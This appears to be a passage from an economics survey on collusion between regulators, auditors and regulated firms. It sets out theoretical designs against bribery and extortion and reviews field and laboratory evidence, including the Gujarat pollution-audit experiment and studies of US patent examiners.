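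2. If the supervisor finds nothing, she and the agent can forge proof of work and share the 10.
3. To prevent this, the principal offers the supervisor 10 for admitting that she found nothing.
4. If she finds genuine proof of work, she can now threaten to hide it and collect that reward. An agent that worked hard has to pay her to tell the truth.

The principal could prevent both bribery and extortion by paying the agent 10 even when the supervisor finds nothing and giving the supervisor no reward for that report. But then an agent who shirked would often receive the full wage.

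Khalil and colleagues found that the principal does better by allowing the forgery in step 2. Suppose the agent pays 5 of the 10 as a bribe. A working agent produces high output half the time, and the supervisor learns the truth in 60% of her investigations. She therefore investigates and finds nothing 20% of the time if the agent works and 40% of the time if it shirks. The bribe costs a working agent 1 on average and a shirking agent 2, so it strengthens the incentive to work. The principal pays 10 in this situation whether it allows bribery or prevents both forms of corruption.

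Extortion weakens the incentive to work because the agent has to pay even after the supervisor has proof that it worked. Khalil and colleagues therefore conclude that the principal should sometimes tolerate bribery but never extortion. The collusion-proofness principle fails here because the reward that prevents bribery makes extortion possible.

The result requires a supervisor who is accurate enough and an agent that does not have all the bargaining power. An agent with all the power would keep the whole 10, and the bribe would no longer act as a penalty. The model also leaves out the harm a false report does to other people. The harm to the public from a forged safety certificate could far exceed the wage the principal pays for it.

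### Who has the upper hand

Bargaining power does not affect the principal in most models of collusion with soft information. In those models, if the regulator or the firm refuses a side contract, each reports whatever suits it best. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2022), in *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion*, instead let the regulator and the firm each commit to a damaging report if the other refuses. For example, a firm might threaten to contradict the regulator, knowing that the legislature will penalise her if their reports differ. Carrying out the threat could hurt the firm too, so it needs a reputation for doing what it says. Mookherjee and Tsumagari have in mind a close-knit trade in which agents and supervisors deal with one another repeatedly.

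In their model, the legislature gains nothing by hiring a regulator whose bargaining power is no greater than the firm's. The firm knows both its own cost and what the regulator has found, so she has no private information to bargain with. The firm can hold her to a fixed payment and keep the rest of what the two receive. It then chooses the reports that bring in the most money given its actual cost. The regulator signs whatever the firm wants, regardless of her findings, so her report adds nothing to what the legislature could learn from the firm alone.

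A regulator with more power than the firm tries to keep more of the money for herself, but she has to leave the firm a rent to learn its cost, as in the model of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues. This makes collusion less efficient, which can help the legislature. Mookherjee and Tsumagari prove this for the case where the legislature buys a single indivisible item, the regulator sees one of two signals, and the signals meet certain further conditions. If the regulator is useful in this case, her value falls as the firm's power rises and reaches zero when the two are equally strong.

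The result assumes that bribes pass without loss and that the firm sees what the regulator has found. It holds whether the firm and the regulator make their deal before or after accepting the legislature's contracts. Mookherjee and Tsumagari leave open what happens if the firm cannot see the regulator's findings. They also note that in Khalil and colleagues' model, an accurate enough supervisor remains useful even if the agent has all the bargaining power.

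Both papers nevertheless imply that the principal benefits from a supervisor who can bargain hard, even though she may use her power for extortion. One way to strengthen her is to stop the agent from choosing its own supervisor. A firm that can choose among many auditors can demand favourable terms from the one it hires, but it loses this leverage if the government assigns the auditor. Mookherjee and Tsumagari offer this as an explanation for the success of such reforms in India and Italy.

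### Not looking and not telling

A firm can pay a regulator to hide what she has found or pay her not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel call a deal made after the inspection "ex post" collusion and one made before it "ex ante" collusion. If the regulator never looks, a later investigator cannot discover that any evidence is missing.

A bonus that stops the regulator from hiding proof may not stop her from taking a bribe not to look for it. In the earlier example, where a low-cost firm has a rent of 2 and half of every bribe is lost, a bonus of 1 stops her from hiding proof of the low cost. Now suppose that an inspection costs her 0.1 in effort and finds proof half the time if the cost is low. A low-cost firm expects to lose 1 from the inspection, so it can offer her a bribe worth up to 0.5 to her if she skips it. Inspecting this firm gives her an expected bonus of 0.5, or 0.4 after the cost of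 effort, so she prefers the bribe. The legislature has to raise the bonus to 1.2 to make inspecting as attractive as the bribe.

The extra 0.2 is the cost of an inspection divided by its chance of success. It would be small if inspections were cheap and usually found proof. In Bac and Kucuksenel's model, the principal can ignore deals made before the inspection if supervision is likely to produce evidence at low cost. Otherwise, the principal has to widen the gap between what the supervisor is paid for evidence and for an empty report.

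De Chiara and Schwarz's conditional ban can also encourage officials to look for evidence when finding it takes effort, because only those who report evidence can take a job in the industry.

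## Designs that make collusion harder

In the 1988 model, the legislature prevents a side contract by outbidding the firm, which is expensive when the stake is large. Later economists looked for cheaper ways to prevent collusion by changing how supervision is organised. Some of their designs make it hard for the firm and the regulator to agree on a bribe, and others add a second monitor.

### Secret differences in pay

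A firm that wants to bribe an inspector has to decide how much to offer. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) proposed paying inspectors different amounts without telling the firm what each one earns.

In one model, a firm chooses whether to commit an offence, such as dumping hazardous waste. An inspector sees what the firm did and may destroy the evidence in return for a bribe. Her agency discovers a false report with probability q and then dismisses her, so she loses her wage w. Destroying evidence therefore costs her b = qw on average. The firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and she accepts if it exceeds b.

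Suppose the offence is worth 1 to the firm and the penalty is 2. If inspectors never took bribes, the penalty would deter the firm. If they do take bribes and all earn the same wage, the firm pays a bribe of b and keeps 1 − b, so the agency has to raise b to 1 to deter it. With q at 0.2, that requires a wage of 5.

Now suppose the agency draws b at random for each inspector. Let F(τ) be the share of inspectors who accept a bribe of τ. The firm gains 1 from the offence, then pays τ if the inspector accepts and 2 if she refuses. The offence does not pay if, for every τ,

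1 − 2 + (2 − τ)F(τ) ≤ 0

The cheapest distribution makes this expression exactly zero for every bribe up to 1:

F(b) = 1/(2 − b), for b between 0 and 1

Half of the inspectors then have b = 0, the rest have values spread between 0 and 1, and no bribe makes the offence profitable.

| Bribe offered | Share of inspectors who accept | Firm's gain if the inspector accepts | Firm's gain if she refuses | Average gain |
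|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Just above 1 | All | 0 | – | 0 |

The average of b is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, compared with 1 under equal pay. The average wage falls from 5 to about 1.5. A simpler scheme, in which half the inspectors have a b of 0 and half have a b of 1, still saves 50%.

The simpler scheme amounts to hiding some hard-to-bribe inspectors among the others. Ortner and Chassang compare it with Operation Ampscam, in which New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them.

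The agency could also pay inspectors more when they report an offence, up to the point where they would start to report innocent firms. Under the best contracts of this kind, the wage in the example falls to 2.2 with equal pay and 0.7 with random pay, so randomness saves the same proportion as before.

Random pay can backfire if inspectors differ in ways the firm cannot see, such as how much they dislike taking bribes. Suppose a firm offers a bribe of 1.5, and an inspector accepts if the bribe exceeds the pay she would lose by accepting plus the money value of her reluctance. The agency can set that pay at 0.5 for every inspector, or at 0 for half of them and 1 for the other half.

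| How reluctant inspectors are | Share who accept under equal pay | Share who accept under unequal pay |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly a little: a share √(x/2) have reluctance below x | 71% | 68% |
| Mostly a lot: a share (x/2)² have reluctance below x | 25% | 31% |

Unequal pay makes bribery harder where most inspectors are only slightly reluctant to take bribes and easier where most are very reluctant. Ortner and Chassang prove more generally that, for a given budget, random pay is best if higher levels of reluctance are steadily rarer, up to the size of the penalty, and equal pay is best if they are steadily more common.

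An agency cannot observe how reluctant inspectors are to take bribes, but it can compare the reports of inspectors on different pay. Suppose inspectors on low, middle and high pay report offences in 2%, 3% and 6% of their inspections, and nearly all of them are on middle pay. The rates for low and high pay average 4%, which is above the 3% for middle pay, so moving a few inspectors from middle pay to the two extremes would reduce offences. If inspectors on middle pay reported 5%, the same move would increase offences. The comparison works because all the inspectors face the same firms and bribe offers, so those who report more refuse more bribes. Comparing total reports before and after a reform is unreliable, because reports can fall when firms commit fewer offences or when they bribe more inspectors.

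If the firm offers the bribe before it commits the offence, it loses very little if the inspector refuses, because it can then obey the law. In that case, even the best random scheme leaves some offences undeterred. In the example, if each unit of wages costs society 0.3 and an offence does damage of 3, the firm still offends about 14% of the time. If the inspector has at least as much bargaining power as the firm, the inspector would take everything the firm saves by avoiding the penalty, so the firm would not profit from the offence even without random wages.

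The agency also has to stick to the wage policy it announced. Once firms believe that some inspectors are expensive to bribe, it could save money by secretly paying all of them the low wage. A fixed wage budget removes this temptation. Inspectors must be unable to prove what they earn, which is hard to ensure if a payslip counts as proof. They may also resent unequal pay for equal work. Ortner and Chassang therefore suggest varying how closely the agency checks each inspector. Closer checks raise b as effectively as higher wages, do not hurt an honest inspector, and are hard to prove to a firm.

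### A lemons problem for the firm

Random wages reduce the cost of honest reports but do not eliminate it. In *Sweet Lemons*, von Negenborn and Pollrich (2020) cut the expected cost to zero by making the firm's payments random too. Their title refers to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, where buyers cannot tell bad cars ("lemons") from good ones. Any price that attracts owners of good cars also attracts owners of lemons, so buyers expect to get a lemon and withdraw.

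Their method also works in the earlier example, where a firm's cost is 8 or 10 and hiding a low cost is worth 2 to the firm. Suppose the regulator knows the cost. As in Baliga's scheme, both parties report it and lose heavily if their reports disagree, so a lie works only if both tell it. Before they can make a deal, the legislature tosses a coin and tells only the regulator the result. The legislature then adds the following amounts to the normal price and salary.

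| Coin | Joint report | Added to the firm's payment | Added to the regulator's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Cost is 8 | +3 | −1.5 |
| Heads | Cost is 10 | −3 | +1.5 |
| Tails | Cost is 8 | −3 | +1.5 |
| Tails | Cost is 10 | +3 | −1.5 |

Each party's added payments average zero. If the true cost is 8, a joint lie has these effects:

- After heads, the regulator gains 3. The firm gains its rent of 2 but loses 6 in added payments, so it is 4 worse off.
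- After tails, the regulator loses 3, while the firm gains the rent of 2 and 6 in added payments, so it is 8 better off.

The firm would like to lie only after tails, but it does not know how the coin fell. If it offers less than 3, the regulator accepts only after heads, when the lie hurts the firm. If it offers 3 or more, the regulator always accepts, but the bribe exceeds the firm's average gain of 2. A regulator who has seen heads is the equivalent of a lemon, and would even pay the firm up to 3 to join in the lie, but the firm would lose 4 by doing so.

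Von Negenborn and Pollrich prove that the method also defeats more elaborate side contracts. The legislature can achieve anything it could if it saw the regulator's signal itself, and the regulator earns nothing extra on average. This holds even if the regulator knows the firm's cost exactly. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues had found such a regulator worthless, but they did not consider secret lotteries.

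The result depends on strong assumptions about risk, commitment and secrecy:

- The firm must be indifferent to risk and able to pay large penalties. The regulator can be risk-averse or protected from fines. In that case, the legislature pays the regulator only bonuses and makes them very rare, so their expected cost is close to zero, but the firm's possible penalty grows without limit. If only the regulator can afford penalties, the two can swap roles. If neither can, the method generally fails.
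- The legislature must run the lottery honestly. It could ask an outside body to do so, or adjust the payments so that every result costs it the same on average and it has no reason to cheat.
- The regulator must be unable to prove the result to the firm. The two must also settle any bribe before they see their official payments, because those payments reveal the result. Von Negenborn and Pollrich consider this reasonable where someone's pay covers many tasks and does not show how much came from each.

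These results also show only that no side contract can upset honest reporting once the regulator and the firm both expect it. They do not rule out other equilibria in which the two collude.

Ordinary audits already involve some of this secrecy. An organisation with a grant from the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme does not know whether an audit is routine or a response to odd figures. Deciding by coin toss whether to fine a firm would go much further, and a public agency would probably struggle to defend it in court.

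### Dividing the work between two regulators

A regulator who does not know everything about a firm may misjudge how large a bribe to ask for. Laffont and Martimort (1999) used this idea in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* to argue for splitting supervision between two or more regulators who each monitor part of the firm.

Suppose one regulator can find evidence about a firm's labour costs and another about its fuel costs. Hiding the labour evidence is worth 3 to the firm if the legislature knows nothing about its fuel costs, but only 1 if the legislature has the fuel evidence too. Regulators receive the full value of any bribe the firm pays. A single regulator covering both areas would know when the labour evidence was worth 3 and could demand that much, so the legislature would have to offer a reward of 3 for reporting it. A regulator who covers only labour does not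 know what the other has found. To be sure the firm accepts, he can ask for no more than 1, so a reward of 1 is enough to make him report the evidence.

The result holds only if regulators make "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its circumstances. In the example, a bolder regulator could ask for 3 and, if the firm refused, hand over his evidence and collect the reward of 1. He would lose nothing by trying, so the legislature would again have to offer 3. Separation should therefore work best where a failed approach is dangerous for the regulator, for instance because the firm might report it. The result also requires that the two regulators not share what they have found, although agencies with overlapping duties usually have good reasons to do so.

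Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that, compared with a single regulator, two regulators who set terms for the same firm one after the other leave it a smaller rent but make production less efficient. He explains the existence of multiple regulators by governments' limited ability to commit to their decisions. A country with several agencies for one industry may therefore not have separated them to prevent collusion.

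### Random checks by an outside auditor

In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) modeled shareholders who rely on auditors to check a manager. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive but never collude. They found that the best contract may use external auditors at random.

The following numbers are invented. A manager faces a penalty of 10 if the internal auditor reports her evidence against him. If bribes pass without loss, the shareholders have to pay her 10 to report it. Now suppose they send an external auditor to check one in four of her clean reports, and fine her 20 if she has hidden something. Two things change:

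- The manager offers at most 7.5 for her silence, because the external auditor may expose him anyway.
- She expects to lose 5 in fines if she accepts.

A reward of 2.5 is now enough. If an external audit costs 4 and the internal auditor finds evidence in one in five inspections, the average cost of rewards and external audits falls from 2 to 1.3 per inspection. If she finds evidence in only one in twenty, the average cost rises from 0.5 to about 1.1, because the shareholders keep paying to check reports that are almost always honest.

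A harsher penalty for the manager cannot simply replace checking. If the shareholders raised the penalty from 10 to 20 without external audits, the manager would offer the internal auditor up to 20 for silence, and the shareholders would have to double the auditor's reward. Kofman and Lawarrée found that the harshest possible deterrence is undesirable for this reason, even if audits are free and penalties can be unlimited. Very light penalties do not work either, because auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

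Random checks also have a credibility problem, because if the threat works, the external auditors find nothing and the shareholders may stop paying for them. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) found that when the principal cannot commit to auditing, an auditor whose independence is easily compromised can be completely useless, and even very stiff sanctions for fraud do not make him worth using. They see this as a reason to demand independent external audits. An external auditor whom the manager selects and pays would not be independent.

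### Choosing what the regulator can learn

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues showed that a moderately accurate regulator can be more useful than a perfectly accurate one. In *Collusion and Delegation under Information Control*, Asseyer (2020) later let the principal choose exactly what the regulator learns, and found that some ways of limiting the regulator's information are much more useful than others.

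In his example, a public buyer wants an item that a supplier can make at a cost of 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. Suppose the item is worth 2.5 to the buyer. Without help, the buyer's best offer is a price of 1, which the supplier accepts a third of the time, giving the buyer an average gain of 0.5. Hiring an official who knows the cost exactly does not improve on this if the official and the supplier can collude.

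Now suppose the official can recognise a cost of 2 but cannot tell 1 from 3. The buyer lets the official choose the price p on these terms:

- If the supplier accepts, the buyer pays p to the supplier and 2 − p to the official.
- If the supplier refuses, the official pays the buyer 1.

When the official sees that the cost is 2, he offers 2 and earns nothing. Otherwise he offers 1. A supplier with a cost of 1 accepts, and the official keeps 1. A supplier with a cost of 3 refuses, and the official pays 1. He therefore breaks even on average, the supplier earns no rent, and the buyer gets the entire average gain from trade, 0.67.

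The buyer pays 2 in total whatever the supplier's price, so any increase in that price comes out of the official's share. The official therefore has no reason to raise it in return for a bribe. His ignorance of the cost matters because if he knew that it was 3, he would turn down the contract rather than pay 1 himself. The buyer could then no longer recover the profit that the official makes when the cost is 1.

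Asseyer suggests how an organisation could create this kind of ignorance. Suppose a project has two tasks, and a supplier's cost is 1 plus the number of tasks outside its speciality. A project with one task of each type costs any supplier 2, while a project with two tasks of the same type costs 1 or 3, depending on the supplier's speciality. The buyer should therefore show the official the project file and withhold the supplier's record. Digital procurement systems make it more practical to control what the official sees, and 29 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had a national system in 2016.

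The official must be able to afford to lose 1. In Asseyer's model, an official who cannot bear any loss is of no use, and one who can bear only a small loss may leave the buyer with less than the full gain. If the item is valuable and the official can bear little loss, the buyer does better dealing with both the official and the supplier than leaving everything to the official. The arrangement would also weaken if the official worked with the same suppliers for years and learned their specialities.

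In the 2018 version of their paper, Pollrich and von Negenborn argue against keeping supervisors partly ignorant, since a better-informed supervisor is always better under their lottery. The disagreement is about which tools the principal has. A principal that can run a secret lottery over both parties' pay should let the supervisor learn as much as possible. Asseyer's advice applies when such a lottery isn't possible, which seems to be the more common situation.

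### Responding to whistleblowers

An employee may know about misconduct that an inspector would never find. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) explain why a policy of investigating every complaint and nothing else can fail when the manager can retaliate.

Under this policy, the manager knows that the employee complained if there is an investigation. He can threaten to punish her after any investigation, and if she believes him, she stays silent. No investigation follows, so he never has to carry out the threat.

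The authorities therefore have to investigate partly at random, so that an investigation no longer reveals who complained. In an invented example, they investigate 60% of cases in which an employee complains and 25% of cases in which nobody does. To maintain his threat, a manager now has to punish a silent employee one time in four. If each punishment costs him 8 in legal fees and lost staff, the threat costs him 2 on average. He would give up any misconduct worth less than 2 to him, even if the investigations carried no penalty.

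Noise has drawbacks. In the example, the authorities ignore 40% of complaints and spend part of their budget investigating managers whom nobody has accused. If employees always told the truth, the authorities would deter more misconduct by following complaints closely. Chassang and Padró i Miquel describe this as a trade-off between responding to information and receiving it. An investigation prompted by a complaint must also look like a random one. If investigators go straight to a document that only one employee has seen, the manager will know who told them.

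Complaint figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. An agency may receive few complaints because the managers it supervises are honest, or because their threats deter people from complaining.

### When to tolerate collusion

All of these designs have drawbacks, and the legislature may do better to let some side deals happen. Kofman and Lawarrée's *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) considers a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. A reward large enough to stop the dishonest auditors from taking bribes also goes to the honest ones, who would have refused anyway. For example, if one auditor in ten is dishonest and the reward is 5, the principal pays 50 for each report that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If a hidden report does less than 50 in harm, the reward is not worth paying. But allowing bribes also weakens the threat that keeps managers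 honest.

Che, Huang and Zhang (2018), in *Supervisory Efficiency, Collusion, and Contract Design*, give a different reason to tolerate collusion, which is that it can correct a supervisor's mistakes. In their model, a supervisor watches two agents and sometimes misjudges how hard they have worked. Agents dislike the risk of an undeserved bad report and want higher pay to accept it. If the principal tolerates collusion, an agent who has worked hard can pay the supervisor to replace a mistaken report with an accurate one. The supervisor's information is soft, so there would be no evidence to examine in a formal appeal.

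An agent who has shirked might also buy a good report, which weakens the incentive to work. Che and colleagues therefore find that tolerating collusion benefits the principal only under certain conditions, and that the principal should allow collusion with only one of the two agents. Their argument, like Khalil and colleagues' case for tolerating bribery, suits a workplace better than safety regulation, where a false report can harm the public.

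## Field and laboratory evidence

If a legislature follows Laffont and Tirole's advice, its regulator will report honestly and take no bribes, so researchers will find little to distinguish it from a regulator that was never at risk of capture. The weak incentives in the firm's contract will not reveal the threat either, because a legislature with an incorruptible regulator also weakens incentives, and may do so to stop the firm from saving money at the expense of quality.

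Regulators and firms that collude hide it. A lenient report is weak evidence of collusion, because the regulator may have found nothing to report. To detect collusion, researchers need either an independent measure of what the regulator could have reported or a way to compare how the same official treats firms that can reward her and firms that cannot.

Many older studies looked only at outcomes. Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007) reports that the most popular question about American utility commissions was whether elected commissioners set lower prices than appointed ones. A price difference could come from voter pressure as easily as from secret deals. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed the earlier evidence alongside Stigler and Peltzman's approach and a three-tier model like Laffont and Tirole's. Moss and Carpenter later concluded that compelling evidence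 no longer supports the more extreme accounts, in which powerful firms always get their way.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution control board of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. The board is the principal, private auditors are the supervisors, and industrial plants are the agents. The researchers had an independent measure of the plants' pollution.

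Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could stay with a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence.

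But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

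- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

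Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors there did not expect these checks, so comparing their readings with the colleges' shows how they normally reported.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, while the colleges found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

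The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

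The board's penalties help explain this pattern, because the worst polluters had the most to lose from a truthful report. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. When they found pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings are genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

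### Which part of the reform worked?

Each part of the Gujarat reform corresponds to something in the theory, but most also had another effect.

| Change | Effect on collusion | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The plant cannot offer the auditor repeat business | The plant cannot shop around for a lenient or cheap auditor |
| Central flat fee | The plant no longer controls the auditor's official pay | The auditor can afford to take the measurements |
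| Repeated readings | A false report is more likely to cost the auditor future work | Careless auditors have a reason to take more care |
| Pay for accuracy | The auditor loses money by misreporting | Careful work earns more |

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of its parts. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and the researchers also expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor whose reports were not checked could return part of a higher fee to the plant and report as before, while one who faced checks but was not randomly assigned could still win business with a reputation for leniency.

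The bonus for accuracy gives the best indication of a single part's effect, because it began a year after the other parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been declining during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Plants under the old system showed no such jump. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how reports would otherwise have changed.

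The low fees under the old system also make it hard to say how much of the false reporting was collusion. An auditor who never took a sample had no evidence to hide. He may have invented a reading below the limit because it was cheap and kept the client happy. The problem was therefore partly a failure to collect evidence and partly a failure to report it. The experiment shows that a supervisor's rewards affect the honesty of reports, which is a central claim of the theory, but it does not show that auditors were taking payment to hide evidence they had found.

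The bonus also differed from the one in Laffont and Tirole's model, which relies on hard information. Auditors in Gujarat could invent readings, so a bonus for finding violations might have led them to invent violations. Rewarding agreement with an independent reading avoids this problem as long as whoever repeats the reading is honest. Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and checkers might start to collude if the system lasted longer than two years.

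They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues test related parts of the mechanism. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when audits were reasonably likely. This fits the prediction that a higher flat salary has no effect unless an official can lose it by misreporting. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared credit ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

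### Patent examiners and their next employers

Researchers can rarely observe favours directly, but they can often find out where an official later went to work. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (2018, revised 2024), Tabakovic and Wollmann used such employment records to study examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners decide whether inventors get patents and how much those patents cover. Senior examiners must approve junior examiners' decisions but usually do so with little scrutiny.

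Inventors mostly apply for patents through law firms, which like to hire former examiners and pay them considerably more than they earned as examiners. Letters between a law firm and an examiner name both at the top, so each knows who the other is.

Tabakovic and Wollmann matched more than a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 with the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. About 63% of the applications succeeded. The table shows how much more often an examiner who later joined a law firm granted patents to particular firms. The ranges reflect different statistical controls, the strictest of which compare decisions by the same examiner.

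| Who filed the application | Increase in the grant rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The firm that later hired the examiner | 8.5 to 11.9 |
| Another firm in the same postcode as that employer | 4.2 to 7.5 |
| Another firm elsewhere in the same city | 1.0 to 3.4 |

The nearby firms matter because an examiner does not know in advance which of them will have a vacancy, so an examiner who hopes to work in Chicago has a reason to please several firms there. The smallest estimate for the rest of the city is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

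Examiners also demanded fewer changes from their future employers. A patent's claims define what it protects, and examiners usually narrow them by adding qualifications. Examination lengthened the shortest independent claim by about 65 words on average, but the increase was 12 to 14 words smaller when the firm later hired the examiner. Errors in the text of the claims make this result less reliable than the one for grant rates.

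The pattern could have causes other than the hope of a job, and Tabakovic and Wollmann tested several of them.

- Some firms may submit better applications, and some examiners may be more generous to everyone. The difference remained when they compared the same examiner's treatment of different firms and allowed for each firm's average success.
- Examiners might choose easy applications from firms they like. The office largely prevents this by assigning applications within each specialist group more or less at random.
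- An examiner might happen to receive good applications from a firm and then decide to work there. But patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that they were worse.
- An examiner might simply like a particular firm. The difference in grant rates averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak years, and there is no obvious reason why personal taste would follow the job market.

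In one study, patent examiners who later moved to law firms granted more patents to firms near the universities they had attended, where they were more likely to find work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not, so loyalty to a familiar place is an unlikely explanation.

Together, these tests are good evidence that the prospect of a job influences examiners. They do not show the other half of the trade, that firms chose or paid examiners according to their leniency. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that leniency need not be the main reason a firm hires someone, and that their results do not imply explicit agreements. An examiner may just avoid annoying people he will soon ask for a job. To test De Chiara and Schwarz's model, researchers would also need to know whether strict examiners got worse offers from the same firms.

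The study does not settle whether governments should restrict patent examiners' moves to law firms. Patents granted by examiners who later made such moves received 6% to 9% more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues. The hope of a private-sector job may attract better examiners or make them work harder, while also biasing them towards a few firms.

Studies of other agencies have reached different conclusions. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that earlier work on American bank examiners tended not to find capture. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, law firms that defended companies hired the harsher prosecutors, as one would expect if employers value skill and prosecutors can show it by bringing tough cases. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that credit rating analysts gave higher ratings to companies that later employed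 them, but only by about 10% of a standard deviation.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise describes assessments that vary by agency. The patent results are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere, particularly where officials work in teams or supervisors check their decisions.

### Utility commissions and the fear of criticism

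Leaver tested her theory that officials on short terms favour firms to protect their own reputations. Her data came from the US state commissions that regulate electricity prices.

When a utility's costs fall, its commission can open a formal review and lower the price. The commission risks criticism from the utility if it opens a review and turns out to be wrong. If it does nothing, the utility stays quiet, and customers may never learn that they are overpaying.

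Leaver compared two predictions about what happens when costs are falling:

- If utilities bribe commissioners, and long terms make this cheaper, commissions with longer terms should open fewer reviews.
- If commissioners fear criticism, those with longer terms should open more reviews.

Contrary to the first prediction, longer terms did not reduce the chance of a review in any of Leaver's estimates. In nearly all of them, longer terms increased that chance more when costs were falling, as the second prediction held. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 12 percentage points for utilities with the lowest operating expenses and had no effect for those with the highest. The average increase was about 6 points. The published version, Leaver (2009), reached the same overall conclusion.

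Customers seemed to benefit as well. Each additional year in the term was associated with a price about 0.067 cents lower per kilowatt-hour. Leaver estimated the saving at roughly $20 a year per household, but her calculation assumes that a household uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A household that uses 10,000 would save about $7.

States did not assign term lengths at random, and commissioners who serve longer may learn to conduct reviews more effectively. Leaver allowed for learning, lasting differences between utilities, and the possibility that term length depends on local conditions, but her result is still weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

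The result counts only against the version of capture in which commissioners with longer terms are cheaper to bribe. That assumption fits models of repeated dealing but need not hold for every kind of inducement. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, for example, a firm can capture officials who serve only briefly. Leaver also notes that laws had largely stopped commissioners from moving to the companies they regulated, so firms already found it hard to use job offers, one of the most important inducements.

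### Bribery in the laboratory

Researchers can observe bribes directly in a laboratory. In *An Experimental Bribery Game*, Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (2002) paired participants, with one acting as a firm and the other as an official. The firm could send the official money. The official then chose between two decisions, one of which helped the firm and harmed other participants, but did not have to help the firm in return for the money.

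Many pairs of participants established a regular exchange of money for favourable decisions. The harm to others had no apparent effect on bribery, but a small risk of losing all their earnings reduced it. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy*, Abbink (2004) gave participants a new partner in every round. Bribes became smaller and harmful decisions less common.

These experiments test how a side contract can survive without a court to enforce it. The results support the idea that repeated dealing helps side contracts survive, and they give some reason to rotate officials. But the game has no legislature that offers the official a reward for evidence, so it does not test the bonus central to the 1988 model. The participants also had no careers to protect, and a new partner could not see whom the firm had hired before.

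### Do threats of capture weaken contracts?

Laffont and Tirole's most distinctive prediction is that a legislature will make bribery less profitable by weakening the firm's incentives. In *Contract Choice, Incentives, and Political Capture in the Public Sector*, Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2010) examined a related question about contracts between public authorities and local transport operators. They asked whether the contracts came from a menu of the kind Laffont and Tirole proposed, a set of options designed so that each operator chooses the terms that suit its costs. They found that the data better fitted a simpler explanation, in which an unsophisticated regulator's political preferences influenced the choice of contract.

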